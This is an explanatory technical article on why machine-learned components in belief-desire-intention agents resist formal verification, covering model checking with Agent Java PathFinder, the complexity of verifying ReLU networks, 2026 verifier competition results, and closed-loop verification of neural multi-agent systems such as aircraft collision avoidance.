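# Why machine-learned components resist formal verification in belief-desire-intention agents, and how an agent's beliefs can be checked

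## Belief-desire-intention agents and what it means to verify one

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a computer program that chooses its actions by reasoning over explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Its beliefs are the statements about the world that it currently treats as true. Its desires are its goals, the states of the world it aims to bring about, and its intentions are the goals it has committed to, together with plans for reaching them. Engineers have tried the design in spacecraft, unmanned aircraft and mobile robots. The mental terms are a programming convention. A belief is an entry in a data structure, and the agent "believes" a statement when the statement is stored as an entry or follows from other entries.

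Belief-desire-intention agents are appealing partly because engineers can prove things about them. Their beliefs, goals and plans are readable text with a fixed meaning, so a tool can check every decision an agent might make against a written requirement. This advantage weakens when part of the agent is trained on data, such as a neural network that turns camera images into beliefs or a language model that writes the plans. Researchers disagree about how much of the advantage they can recover, and how.

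### From a theory of intention to programming languages

The model began in the philosophy of Michael Bratman, who in the 1980s described people as planning agents. He argued that desires and intentions both incline a person to act, but an intention also involves commitment. Someone who intends to catch the evening train has stopped weighing the alternatives and begun to work out how to reach the station, so the intention persists over time and further plans build on it.

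Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff then formalized these ideas in a temporal logic with possible-worlds semantics and separate operators for belief, goal and intention (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025, *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*). In this semantics, an agent believes a statement if it is true in every world consistent with the agent's information.

Programming languages for these agents followed. Rao published AgentSpeak in 1996, and Jason is an interpreter, written in Java, for an extended version of it. GWENDOLEN, which Louise Dennis and Berndt Farwer introduced in 2008, grew out of early design work on a verification tool. A plan in these languages has three parts: a trigger (usually a new goal or a new belief), a guard that lists what the agent must and must not believe for the plan to apply, and a body of steps to carry out.

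The languages implement far less than the full logic. In *Model checking agent programming languages*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011) treat belief as a query. The interpreter looks for a statement in the belief base, the stored set of statements that the agent holds true, or tries to derive it with simple if-then rules. Their verification tool cannot express one agent's beliefs about another agent's beliefs. These restrictions let a computer settle quickly whether the agent believes a given statement, which verification depends on.

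### One turn of the cycle

A BDI agent runs in a loop. Sensors, or software that interprets their output, deliver percepts, which are single pieces of information about the surroundings. A belief revision function combines the percepts with the agent's existing beliefs and resolves conflicts between them. An option generation function then uses the updated beliefs and current intentions to produce the desires the agent could pursue. Desires may contradict one another, but intentions must be consistent, so a filter drops desires that are unachievable or conflict with existing intentions, and the rest become intentions. The agent then selects a plan for an intention and acts, which changes the world and so affects the next percepts. In most BDI systems, a programmer has written the plans in advance and the agent only chooses among them.

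A small invented case makes the steps concrete. An inspection robot travels along a corridor from one equipment bay to the next. A trained classifier labels each camera image, and its label adds either the belief clear(ahead) or the belief person(ahead). The robot's program, in simplified notation, starts like this:

```
Beliefs      at(bay3)   battery(ok)   person(ahead)
Desires      at(bay4)   at(dock)
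Rule         clear(ahead) and person(ahead) cannot both hold
Plan 1       if clear(ahead), move
Plan 2       if not clear(ahead), stop
```

Here "not clear(ahead)" means clear(ahead) is absent from the belief base. The robot carries out exactly one of the two plans on every turn. Suppose a worker who was standing in the corridor has just left.

| Step | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | The classifier labels a new image | Percept: clear(ahead) |
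| Belief revision | The percept conflicts with person(ahead); the function keeps the newer statement and deletes the older | Beliefs: at(bay3), battery(ok), clear(ahead) |
| Option generation | The robot has reached neither of its two goals | Options: at(bay4), at(dock) |
| Filtering | The goals lie in opposite directions, and battery(ok) removes the reason to dock | Intention: at(bay4) |
| Plan execution | The guard of plan 1 holds | Action: move |

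Keeping the newer statement is one policy among many, and theories of belief revision differ over which to prefer. Working languages may do much less at this step. Bordini, Dennis and colleagues, in *Automated Verification of Multi-Agent Programs*, give a typical rule for adding a belief b to a belief base BB:

⟨BB, +b : I, S⟩ → ⟨BB ∪ {b}, I, S′⟩

I is the stack of things to do, with "add b" on top, and S and S′ are stages of the cycle. The new belief base is the old one plus b. The rule does not test whether b contradicts anything in BB, so a programmer who wants the older belief gone has to have it deleted separately. With this rule alone, the corridor robot could hold clear(ahead) and person(ahead) together, and it would move because the guard of plan 1 checks only clear(ahead).

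### Specification, verification and model checking

Formal verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that every possible behaviour of a system meets its specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Testing is faster but samples only some behaviours. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes two ways to prove a property φ. In deductive verification, someone describes the system by a logical formula ψ and proves that ψ implies φ, which usually takes an expert. In model checking, a computer explores all possible executions of M, a description of the system with finitely many states, to establish that φ is true of M. The search is automatic, and if φ fails, it produces an execution that violates φ.

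For BDI agents the property has to mention beliefs and goals as well as events. The language that Dennis and several co-authors developed for this purpose starts from linear temporal logic, in which □ means "at every moment from now on" and ◇ means "at some moment". It adds operators for what an agent believes (B), has as a goal (G), intends (I) and last did (A), and one for percepts that hold in the environment (P). A natural safety property for the corridor robot is:

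□( A(robot, move) ⇒ B(robot, clear(ahead)) )

This property means that whenever the robot's last action was to move, the robot believes the way ahead is clear. Dennis and colleagues verified a property of the same form for a simulated search-and-rescue robot written in GWENDOLEN. Whenever that robot believes it can leave the area, it believes either that it has found the trapped human or that the area is empty.

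Such properties concern the agent's beliefs, which may be false. If the classifier fails to detect a worker and outputs clear(ahead), the corridor robot drives towards the worker and still satisfies its specification.

### How Agent Java PathFinder explores every run

Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) is a program model checker, so it explores the runs of the agent program itself and needs no separate model. It extends Java PathFinder, a checker for Java code. Java programs normally run on a virtual machine, a layer of software that executes their instructions. Java PathFinder replaces this with a virtual machine that can save its state, return to it later and continue differently. In the 2011 paper, Dennis and colleagues added Java classes for belief bases, plan libraries and intentions on top of Java PathFinder. Programmers can use these classes to build interpreters for different BDI languages.

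To check a property, the tool negates it and turns the negation into an automaton, a small state machine that follows a run and tracks whether that run could still violate the property. The agent program then runs through one complete reasoning cycle. The tool queries the agent's data structures for each belief, goal or action that the property mentions, and advances the automaton accordingly. Wherever the run could continue in more than one way, because a different percept might arrive or another thread might run first, the virtual machine stores a backtrack point and later returns to it. If it reaches a state it has reached before, it abandons that path, since the search already covers whatever follows. If the automaton enters a loop made up only of accepting states, the run violates the property.

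The corridor robot is small enough to check by hand if we ignore its position and battery and assume that every image yields exactly one of the two labels. At the start, the robot believes person(ahead) and has not yet acted. The first label leads either to a state with clear(ahead) and the action move, or to a state with person(ahead) and the action stop. From each of these, the next label leads to one of the same two states. There are therefore only three reachable states and six transitions, and because the property holds in all three states, it holds for runs of any length. If a programmer had left the guard off plan 1, the search would reach a state with person(ahead) and the action move, and the programmer could use the path to that state to see what went wrong.

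The search must also include the world outside the agent, so the user supplies a Java program that stands in for the environment. For the search-and-rescue robot, this program randomly reported either a human sighting or none, so that the checker tried both. Which percepts a proof should cover is a substantial question, and one school of thought holds that it should cover all of them.

Explicit beliefs and plans make this procedure possible. The belief base is a finite set of named statements, so the tool can determine after every cycle whether the robot believes clear(ahead), and can recognise when two states are the same. The guards contain the beliefs on which each choice depends, so an analyst can see from the program which percepts could affect a decision, and the checker needs to vary only those.

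Exhaustive search still takes a lot of computation, because the number of states tends to grow exponentially with the size of the system. Bordini and colleagues timed a check that a single agent eventually picks up an object. Unmodified Java PathFinder took just over seven minutes and visited 11,080 states, while AJPF took four seconds and visited 11. Much of the reduction came from treating stretches of internal computation as single steps and examining the agent only at the end of a cycle, so users must write properties that do not depend on what happens inside a cycle. The corridor property illustrates why, because just after a new person(ahead) has replaced clear(ahead), and before plan 2 has run, the last action is still move but the robot no longer believes that the way is clear. Dennis and colleagues still called their tool slow in 2011. They also had not proved that their interpreter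 for GOAL, another BDI language, reproduces its published semantics, so a proof about a GOAL program is guaranteed to hold only for the program as their interpreter runs it.

*A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) applies AJPF to a close relative of the corridor robot. A simulated rover visits 12 waypoints in a nuclear waste store, and a GWENDOLEN agent decides where it goes next. One verified property is that if the agent believes there is dangerous radiation, it eventually believes that it is heading for the entrance:

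□( B(rover, danger_red) ⇒ ◇ B(rover, going(0)) )

Another requirement was harder to express. In the first version, the rover had to eventually perform the action "inspect" after arriving at a waypoint. That action does not name a waypoint, so a program could skip the inspection at waypoint 4 and still satisfy the property by inspecting waypoint 5. Model checking would have passed this faulty program, because it only checks a program against the property as written. The researchers therefore verified a second version, which refers to the agent's own record of having made the inspection.

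The rover's beliefs about radiation come from a program with three branches. It labels readings below 120 green, readings from 120 up to 250 orange, and anything higher red. The researchers proved by hand that it gives every reading the right label, which they could do because two numbers define the three labels. The corridor robot's classifier does the equivalent job for images, but it can't be proved correct in this way because nobody has a definition of "person" in terms of pixels.

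### Where a learned component can enter

A learned component is a part of the agent whose behaviour comes from training on data. The most obvious place for one is perception. Agiollo and Omicini describe a 2012 robot architecture by Wei and Hindriks that uses a support vector machine to identify objects and the language GOAL for symbolic reasoning. A support vector machine learns the boundary between categories from labelled examples. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a similar division, with a BDI agent making the high-level decisions and machine learning handling narrower tasks such as classifying images. The corridor robot has this structure. Its plans are still ordinary program text, so the proof that it moves only when it believes the way is clear still holds, but the proof doesn't show that the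 belief is true.

Belief revision is a second place where a learned component can enter an agent, though few systems use it. In 2021 Montagna and colleagues connected a decision tree, a learned sequence of simple tests, to an agent written in Jason. The tree's prediction enters the belief base as a suggested action, and the agent chooses whether to follow it or rely on rules written by human experts. Agiollo and Omicini class this as belief revision, but they note that most work under that heading turns sensor outputs into beliefs and neglects how to resolve conflicts between them. In the corridor, a learned component that did resolve conflicts would determine whether the agent keeps clear(ahead) or person(ahead) when the two conflict. Whether the agent obeyed the rule that both cannot hold would then depend on training, unless another part of the program enforced it.

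Learned components are used more in planning than in any other part of the cycle. Bosello and Ricci adapt a BDI agent's plans over its lifetime using reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error in response to rewards. In many newer systems, a language model writes the plan as text. Either method could replace "if clear(ahead), move" in the corridor robot, which would remove the guard that AJPF relied on. To prove anything about when the robot moves, an engineer would then have to analyse the learned component itself, restrict what it can produce, or check each plan as it appears.

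## Why learned components resist verification

Researchers have added machine learning to some parts of the belief-desire-intention cycle far more often than to others. Agiollo and Omicini surveyed 98 papers on such agents, including some that fit the design but never use the term. In 81 of them, machine learning represents beliefs, does the planning, or both. Only 7 apply it to belief revision, and none to option generation, the step that proposes goals. They write that this is "probably" because several steps call for formal verification, or at least for some way to check the agent's updated state and patch it if necessary, and black-box models barely allow either.

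That is a conjecture from counts, and other explanations also fit the counts. Agiollo and Omicini suggest the popularity of language models. Half of the papers use a language model, which readily turns a description of the surroundings into textual beliefs and textual beliefs into a plan, so researchers who start from the model end up working on those two modules. The search may also have skewed the result, since one of its four queries names planning and none names belief revision. Planning also fits the verification explanation poorly. The proof about the corridor robot depended on the guard in its plan, so a learned planner needs checking at least as much as a learned belief revision function does, yet planning is one of the two most popular places to put learning.

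The survey therefore does not show that the difficulty of verification influenced anyone's choices. The difficulty is well documented, though, and has several separate causes.

### Nobody can write down what a person looks like

A verifier needs a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to prove. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) consider this property hard, and perhaps sometimes impossible, to specify for modules such as one that distinguishes humans from other objects. The corridor robot's classifier should output person(ahead) exactly when the image shows a person, but "shows a person" is not a formula over pixels. A formula that a computer could evaluate would itself be a person detector, and engineers train networks because they cannot write such a formula.

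In practice they verify a substitute, usually local robustness. Take an image x₀ that a human has labelled c, and choose a small number ε. The network f is robust at x₀ if

|xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i ⇒ f(x) = c

for all images x. With ε = 1/255, each pixel value may move by one brightness step, and the label must stay the same. This is an exact statement that needs no definition of a person, because the human who labelled x₀ has supplied the judgement. For the same reason it covers only the immediate neighbourhood of x₀. A proof for one photograph of a worker standing in the corridor implies nothing about a photograph of the same worker crouching. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, accordingly describe current guarantees for networks as partial, since they do not cover the whole input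 space.

Some learned components do have specifications. ACAS Xu is a prototype system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its networks take five numbers describing the state of the aircraft and score five possible advisories. Because the inputs have a physical meaning, engineers could write ten properties defining which advisories are acceptable in which situations. The rover's radiation labels were easy to specify for the same reason. So the lack of a specification is mainly a problem for perception and language, where BDI agents most need learning.

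Seshia and colleagues propose to avoid the problem by specifying the whole system instead of the network. A requirement that a vehicle keep a minimum distance from every object is easy to state in terms of positions and distances. For the corridor robot, the requirement would be that it never drives into a person. This gives the verifier a property to prove, but the proof must now connect positions in the corridor to pixels in the image, which requires a model of how the positions produce the pixels.

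### Exact analysis and its cost

AJPF could check the corridor robot by trying both possible labels, which led to three reachable states. A checker can't try every possible camera image in the same way, even with a precise property. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an indoor-robotics test with colour images of only 32 by 56 pixels. Each image consists of 5,376 numbers, and if each can take 256 values, the number of possible images has 12,947 digits. Verification tools therefore reason about whole sets of inputs at once.

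Most of the networks they analyse consist of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Here is a network with two of them and one input x between 0 and 1:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

Suppose the specification requires that y never exceed 0.6. Interval arithmetic, the method that needs the least computation, calculates the range of each quantity from the ranges of its inputs. Since x lies in [0, 1], so does ReLU(x). The quantity x − 0.5 lies in [−0.5, 0.5], so the second unit's output lies in [0, 0.5]. The lower bound on y is therefore 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, and the upper bound is 1 − 0 = 1. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the property, because the method ignores the fact that both units receive the same x. For y to equal 1, x would have to be 1 in the first unit and at most 0.5 in the second.

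Splitting the problem at the point where the second unit switches on recovers the lost information:

| Case | Second unit | Formula for y | Range of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| x from 0 to 0.5 | off | x | [0, 0.5] |
| x from 0.5 to 1 | on | x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5 | 0.5 only |

The true range is [0, 0.5], and the property holds.

The first unit needed no split because its input is never negative. Every unit whose input can have either sign doubles the number of on/off patterns, so ten such units give 1,024 patterns, twenty give more than a million, and the 300 units in an ACAS Xu network would give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many of these patterns cannot occur. With one input, twenty units in one layer have at most twenty switching points, which divide the range of x into at most 21 pieces. With two inputs, the maximum is 211. But with twenty inputs, all 1,048,576 patterns are possible, and an image has thousands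 of inputs.

Without the ReLUs, the network would be one linear function and easy to analyze. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) says that such nonlinear functions can move the problem "from P to NP". More exactly, deciding whether any input violates a given property of a ReLU network is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed "yes". Checking is quick because, once we specify which ReLUs are on and which are off, the network becomes a set of linear equations, and standard methods can determine whether a violating input with that pattern exists.

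The hardness follows from the fact that ReLU networks can encode logic puzzles. In the puzzle known as 3-SAT, the task is to make a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c" true together by choosing true or false for each variable. Edoardo Manino contributed a set of such puzzles to the competition, each encoded as a network with one hidden layer, taking inspiration from constructions in *Reluplex* (2017). One way to build the encoding represents each variable as a number from 0 (false) to 1 (true). The example clause becomes the unit

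ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c)

which outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. To rule out values strictly between 0 and 1, the network also computes ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) for each variable, which is zero at both ends and positive in between. Some input makes all these terms zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would thus be fast on every such puzzle, and most computer scientists believe that no algorithm is.

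This result concerns the worst case. Four tools in the 2026 competition solved all 100 of Manino's puzzles, which had up to 100 variables. Reluplex postpones splitting by letting a unit's input and output be temporarily inconsistent and repairing the inconsistencies as it goes. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which concerns image-processing networks, many ReLUs never need a split.

The leading tools now get further with better bounds. Instead of a fixed range for each unit, they keep one straight line above its output and one below. In the example, for x between 0 and 1, the line 0.5x lies above ReLU(x − 0.5) and the line x − 0.5 lies below it. Substituting these lines gives

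y ≥ x − 0.5x = 0.5x ≥ 0

y ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5

which is the exact range, without any split. The choice of line matters, because the constant 0 also lies below the second unit and would have given only y ≤ 1. The competition's winner, a tool named α,β-CROWN, searches for good slopes automatically. In larger networks the gaps between lines and units add up from layer to layer, and splitting becomes necessary again. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal competitor, uses lines of this kind but never splits. It proved 54 of the 139 true properties in the ACAS Xu benchmark, while α,β-CROWN proved all of them.

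### What verifiers can handle

In 2026 the competition's main track had 3,373 problems, and α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, or about 94%. The smallest networks had about 100 parameters, the numbers that training normally sets, and the largest had 138 million. The teams voted on which benchmarks to include, and the people who proposed the benchmarks often filtered the problems and set the time limits, so the 94% doesn't estimate how often verification succeeds in general. Results on individual benchmarks are more informative, and the table gives the winner's results on six of them. "Refuted" means the tool found an input that violates the property.

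| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same label throughout a region containing rewordings of a sentence | 418 | 662 | 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu aircraft advisories | 13,000 | Ten properties written by engineers | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label if each pixel value changes by at most 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 200 |
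| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Same label under limited pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 45 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same label under limited pixel changes | 127 | 33 | 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label when between one and all pixels change | 18 | 0 | 18 |

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The tool settled every problem for VGG-16 but left 77 open for vision transformers almost 2,000 times smaller. Some of the VGG-16 properties let only one pixel vary, which leaves few units undecided. The transformers contain nonlinear operations other than ReLU, and the team that proposed them had removed the images that a simple method could already verify. That team had also made the transformers shallow and narrow so that they would be easier to verify, and the transformers classify only about 60% of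 ordinary test images correctly.

Language models are much further from being verified. In November 2026 the programmer Simon Willison wrote about running Qwen 3.8 27B, a transformer with 27 billion parameters, on a laptop. That is roughly 200 times as many parameters as VGG-16 has. The networks in the chatbot benchmark only sort sentences into two classes, after a separate language model has converted each sentence to 30 numbers. A proof that a language model never writes an unsafe plan for the corridor robot would have to cover sequences of generated words, and the published descriptions of the 2026 benchmarks include nothing of that kind.

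Engineers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them somewhat less accurate. Konstantin Kaulen contributed six image classifiers trained in this way. One labels 83.5% of its test images correctly, but the verifier could prove for only 66% of the images that the correct label would stay the same if each pixel value changed by up to 2/255. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures are 57% and 35%. Across all six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 checks did not finish within the 1,000-second limit.

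Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once and NeuralSAT 94 times. Agate, an early prototype, did so 955 times, partly because of a late bug in how it wrote out its counterexamples. Some errors may have gone unnoticed. ACT reported that it had proved all 200 vision transformer properties, 77 more than the winner. The organisers reject a claimed proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample, and the benchmark's designers had filtered out images for which a standard attack could find one. ACT's result could therefore be the best in the field or an undetected mistake. The organisers eventually want to require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

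### Cameras, light and rounding

A proof about a robot whose network takes images from a camera needs some account of which images the camera can produce. Verification usually models an environment that can do more than the real one. That worked for the corridor robot as long as its environment consisted of two labels, either of which might arrive at any time. But if any image could arrive at any time, the model would include a picture of an empty corridor arriving while a worker is standing there, and the verifier would report a collision that might never happen. Seshia and colleagues expect so many of these false alarms in a setting like city traffic that verification would become useless. A tighter model would have to describe lighting, dirt on the lens, clothing and much else, and they doubt that anyone could list all the relevant variables.

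Păsăreanu and colleagues studied an aircraft that uses a camera and a neural network to steer along a taxiway. They likewise judged it infeasible to formally verify the network and camera together, partly because the network is complex and partly because nobody can precisely model the camera and the random changes in its surroundings. They analysed only the rest of the system.

Another option is to replace the camera with a second neural network that generates the images. Ali Arjomandbigdeli and Stanley Bak proposed a benchmark that does this for a taxiing controller. The verifier then has to consider only four numbers: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error, and two that represent variation in the surroundings. α,β-CROWN settled all 60 problems. Such a proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, and how closely these resemble real camera images has to be measured.

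The images in the indoor-robotics test mentioned above are more realistic, because they come from detailed three-dimensional scans of rooms. The test checks whether an object classifier gives the same output when the camera moves slightly. α,β-CROWN proved that it does in 93 of 100 cases and that it doesn't in 6. However, the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards, or a turn of 0.00025 degrees, so the corridor robot would leave the region covered by such a proof almost as soon as it started moving.

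A smaller gap separates the mathematics of the proof from the arithmetic of the computer. Many verification methods treat weights and outputs as real numbers, but a computer stores them with limited precision and rounds after each step. An extreme example makes the effect visible. Over the real numbers,

ReLU(x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 = x

for every x between 0 and 1, so it's easy to prove that the output is at least 0.5 whenever x is. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, neighbouring numbers near 100 million are 8 apart. The computer therefore rounds the sum back to 100 million and outputs 0 for every x in the range. The proof is valid, and the program violates the property.

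Rounding errors in real networks are usually far smaller and matter only close to a boundary, but they have caused trouble in the competition. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated a property only within a small tolerance, so in principle one tool could prove a property and another refute it, and the organisers would have to count both answers as correct. In 2026 they allowed no tolerance on the inputs and ran every counterexample on one fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline verdicts reproducible but still dependent on the implementation, because another program may add the same numbers in a different order and round differently. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, study the direct remedy of verifying the network's code together with its rounding.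 Rounding is probably the easiest of the obstacles to manage. An engineer who needs y to stay below 0.6 can prove a bound of 0.59 and show separately that rounding contributes less than 0.01.

### Would AI-written proofs help?

AI can now write proofs in languages such as Lean, in which a computer checks every step. If a lack of human patience was the obstacle to verifying networks, AI could remove it.

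Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe used Claude Code, an AI coding agent, to create a verifier called Vibecheck in two months. It came second in the 2026 competition, solving 3,108 problems in the main track to the winner's 3,164, with no incorrect results. This suggests that AI can build a first-rate verifier quickly. But Vibecheck combines established techniques such as linear bounds and case splitting, so its success does not suggest a way to avoid the computation that verification requires. A more inventive prover could find short proofs that today's tools miss, but some true properties may not have short proofs. Unless the complexity classes NP and coNP are equal, which most researchers doubt, the shortest proofs of some true properties of ReLU networks grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the network, whatever proof method is used.

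Making proofs easier to produce also doesn't supply the missing specification. A prover needs a precise statement to prove, and nobody has precisely defined what counts as a person in an image. An AI system could draft a definition, and a proof could then show that the classifier satisfies it, but someone would still have to judge whether the definition matches what the robot's owners intend. The rover's first inspection property was precise but didn't capture what its engineers wanted. Vojdani (2026), in *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving*, says the weakness of formal verification is that modelling takes a lot of effort, and notes that language-model agents make things up.

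Many of the properties that engineers want are also false. α,β-CROWN found violations in 662 of the 1,080 chatbot problems, so no prover can prove those properties. Engineers can only make them hold by changing the network, which risks introducing new errors elsewhere.

The benefits are likely to be larger for conventional software. Willison (2025) reports Martin Kleppmann's prediction that AI will bring formal verification into the mainstream, because generated code needs stronger checks and language models make the difficult proof tools easier to use. *FM Meets AI* introduces add-ons that let agents such as Claude Code choose a verification tool, select a property, run the tool and interpret the result. A BDI agent contains plenty of code that would benefit. For instance, an AI prover might now supply the missing correctness proof for the GOAL interpreter with modest effort.

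The speaker in *Provably Safe AI*, an undated talk published by FAR.AI, goes further and urges developers to stop assuming that they will deploy powerful neural networks directly. The alternative is to have AI write ordinary programs along with proofs that they are correct. The talk gives success rates of 27% for the language Lean, 44% for Rust and 82% for Dafny, and the speaker expected them to rise soon. This is a serious option for the corridor robot's plans and belief revision function, because an engineer can specify exactly what both should do. The image classifier is harder to replace, because proving its replacement correct would still require a definition of a person.

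## The view that the network and the agent should be verified together

Alessio Lomuscio, Michael Akintunde, Elena Botoeva and Panagiotis Kouvaros at Imperial College London set out to verify the whole loop: the network, the rules that pick an action from its output, and the environment that the action changes. Checks on a standalone network leave out the environment, so they cannot show how an agent behaves over several steps.

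Suppose the corridor robot's network receives the distance to a worker instead of an image, and outputs clear(ahead) whenever the worker is more than 1.5 metres away. The worker stands still, and the robot starts at least half a metre away. If the robot advances one metre per turn, it never comes closer than half a metre. If it advances two metres per turn, it hits a worker who is 1.8 metres away. Both robots contain the same network, so verifying the network alone cannot show which robot is safe.

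Verifying the loop also makes it possible to prove the kind of system-level requirement that Seshia and colleagues proposed, that the robot never drives into a person, whereas AJPF's proof covered only what the robot believes. Such a proof can hold even if the network makes harmless errors, such as a wrong label at ten metres that it corrects before the robot gets close.

### Neural interpreted systems

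*Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) introduced a formal model of such a loop, called a neural interpreted system. Each agent has a private state, such as its own speed, and a percept, which is the output of a ReLU network. A protocol lists the actions the agent may take for each combination of private state and percept. The environment has its own state, such as the positions of all the vehicles. On every turn, each agent picks a permitted action, and the private states and the environment change accordingly. Each network then computes a new percept to replace the old one.

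Only the percept comes from a learned component. The protocol is ordinary logic, like the guards in a BDI plan, and the private state and percept together serve as a belief base. But the model has no explicit goals or intentions, and no belief revision function, since each new percept overwrites the last. The researchers list richer symbolic reasoning as future work.

### From a question about strategy to a list of inequalities

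Their main example involves two aircraft, the "ownship" and the "intruder". The property

⟪own⟫Xᵏ safe

means that the ownship can choose its actions so that the aircraft are safely apart after k steps, whatever the intruder does. A positive answer is weaker than it sounds. The definition lets the ownship's choices vary with the full state of the system, including facts that its pilot cannot perceive. The proof therefore shows that a good choice exists at each step, but the pilot may have no way to identify it.

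The group's tool, VenMAS, turns the question into a mixed-integer linear program. This is a list of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers, and commercial solvers can determine whether any assignment satisfies the whole list. A variable δ that must be 0 or 1 acts as a switch that turns a ReLU on or off. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2021), in *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments*, give the encoding. If the unit's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output y must satisfy

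y ≥ 0

y ≥ z

y ≤ u·δ

y ≤ z − l·(1 − δ)

When δ = 1, the last line becomes y ≤ z. With the second line, this gives y = z, and the first line then requires z to be at least 0. When δ = 0, the third line becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0, and the second line requires z to be at most 0. In each case, the remaining inequality adds no further restriction. The solver's search over values of δ is the case splitting described earlier.

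The rest of the loop fits the same format. If a pilot may choose between two accelerations, two switches with δ₁ + δ₂ = 1 select one of them. Over one second, the aircraft move according to

h′ = h + (v_int − v_own) + ½(a_int − a_own)

where h is the intruder's altitude relative to the ownship, v is a climb rate and a is an acceleration. VenMAS copies the constraints for each step and joins the copies end to end. The solver then looks for a starting state from which the intruder can answer every choice of the ownship and keep the aircraft too close at step k. Such a state is a counterexample, and if none exists, the property holds.

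All this assumes a known, piecewise-linear model of the environment. Akintunde and colleagues reply that piecewise-linear functions can approximate curved ones to any precision, and their 2021 model lets one action have several possible outcomes. Both widen the range of systems the method can handle. But a proof applies to the real system only if the model's possible outcomes include what actually happens and the engineer has allowed for the approximation error.

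### What the complexity results mean

For properties with a fixed number of steps, Akintunde and colleagues proved that verification is PSPACE-hard and lies within coNEXPTIME. PSPACE-hard means at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes. A standard example is deciding whether a formula of the form "for every a there is a b such that for every c..." is true, and a contest between two aircraft has the same alternating structure. The coNEXPTIME upper limit means that whenever the property is false, there is evidence of at most exponential length that a computer can check in exponential time.

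Verifying a single network is only NP-complete. The harder cases come from alternating choices, and repeating the network over time does not by itself explain them. For one agent that must stay safe for a given number of steps, the 2021 paper proves that verification is coNP-complete, the same level of difficulty as proving a property of one network.

Without a limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, so no program can give the right answer for every agent and every property. The proof constructs an environment whose state includes numbers such as 0.2101, with their digits serving as a computer's memory. Piecewise-linear arithmetic is enough to read and rewrite the digits, so the system can carry out any computation. Deciding whether it ever reaches a certain state is then equivalent to deciding whether an arbitrary program halts. The construction depends on numbers with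 unlimited digits. A real computer has finitely many states, so the problem is decidable in principle, but there are far too many states to search.

### Two aircraft and a few seconds

Akintunde and colleagues tested VenMAS on VerticalCAS, a prototype that advises a pilot every second on whether to climb or descend. Each aircraft had nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory. Each network had four inputs, seven hidden layers of 45 units, and nine outputs that scored the possible next advisories.

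Within each set of starting states, only the relative altitude varied, by four feet. The ownship descended at 5 feet per second, the intruder climbed at 5 feet per second, and they had 25 seconds left before they lost horizontal separation. Every starting state put the aircraft within 100 feet of each other vertically, which is unsafe under the property being checked, and VenMAS checked whether the ownship could get them out of that band. Each pilot could choose between two accelerations, so there were four combinations per second and 1,024 sequences over five seconds. The table gives run times in seconds for the version of VenMAS that encodes the whole problem as a single program.

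| Steps | Intruder 30 ft below | 10 ft above | 50 ft above | 90 ft above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 4.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 303 | 994 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| 4 | over an hour | over an hour | 3.20 | 3.40 |
| 5 | over an hour | over an hour | 9.63 | 9.22 |

A second version splits the question into many smaller programs. Run one after another, these took 59 seconds instead of 303 for three steps starting from 30 feet below, but more than an hour for three steps from each of the other starting positions.

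Whether the property held depended on the starting state, and some of the one-step verdicts can be worked out by hand. If the aircraft start at most 52 feet apart, their climb rates add 10 feet in the first second, and the strongest accelerations in the model, 11.7 feet per second squared in opposite directions, add another 11.7 feet. The separation is then at most 73.7 feet, so the ownship can't reach safety in one step. The same calculation shows that it can't do so from 10 feet above or 30 feet below.

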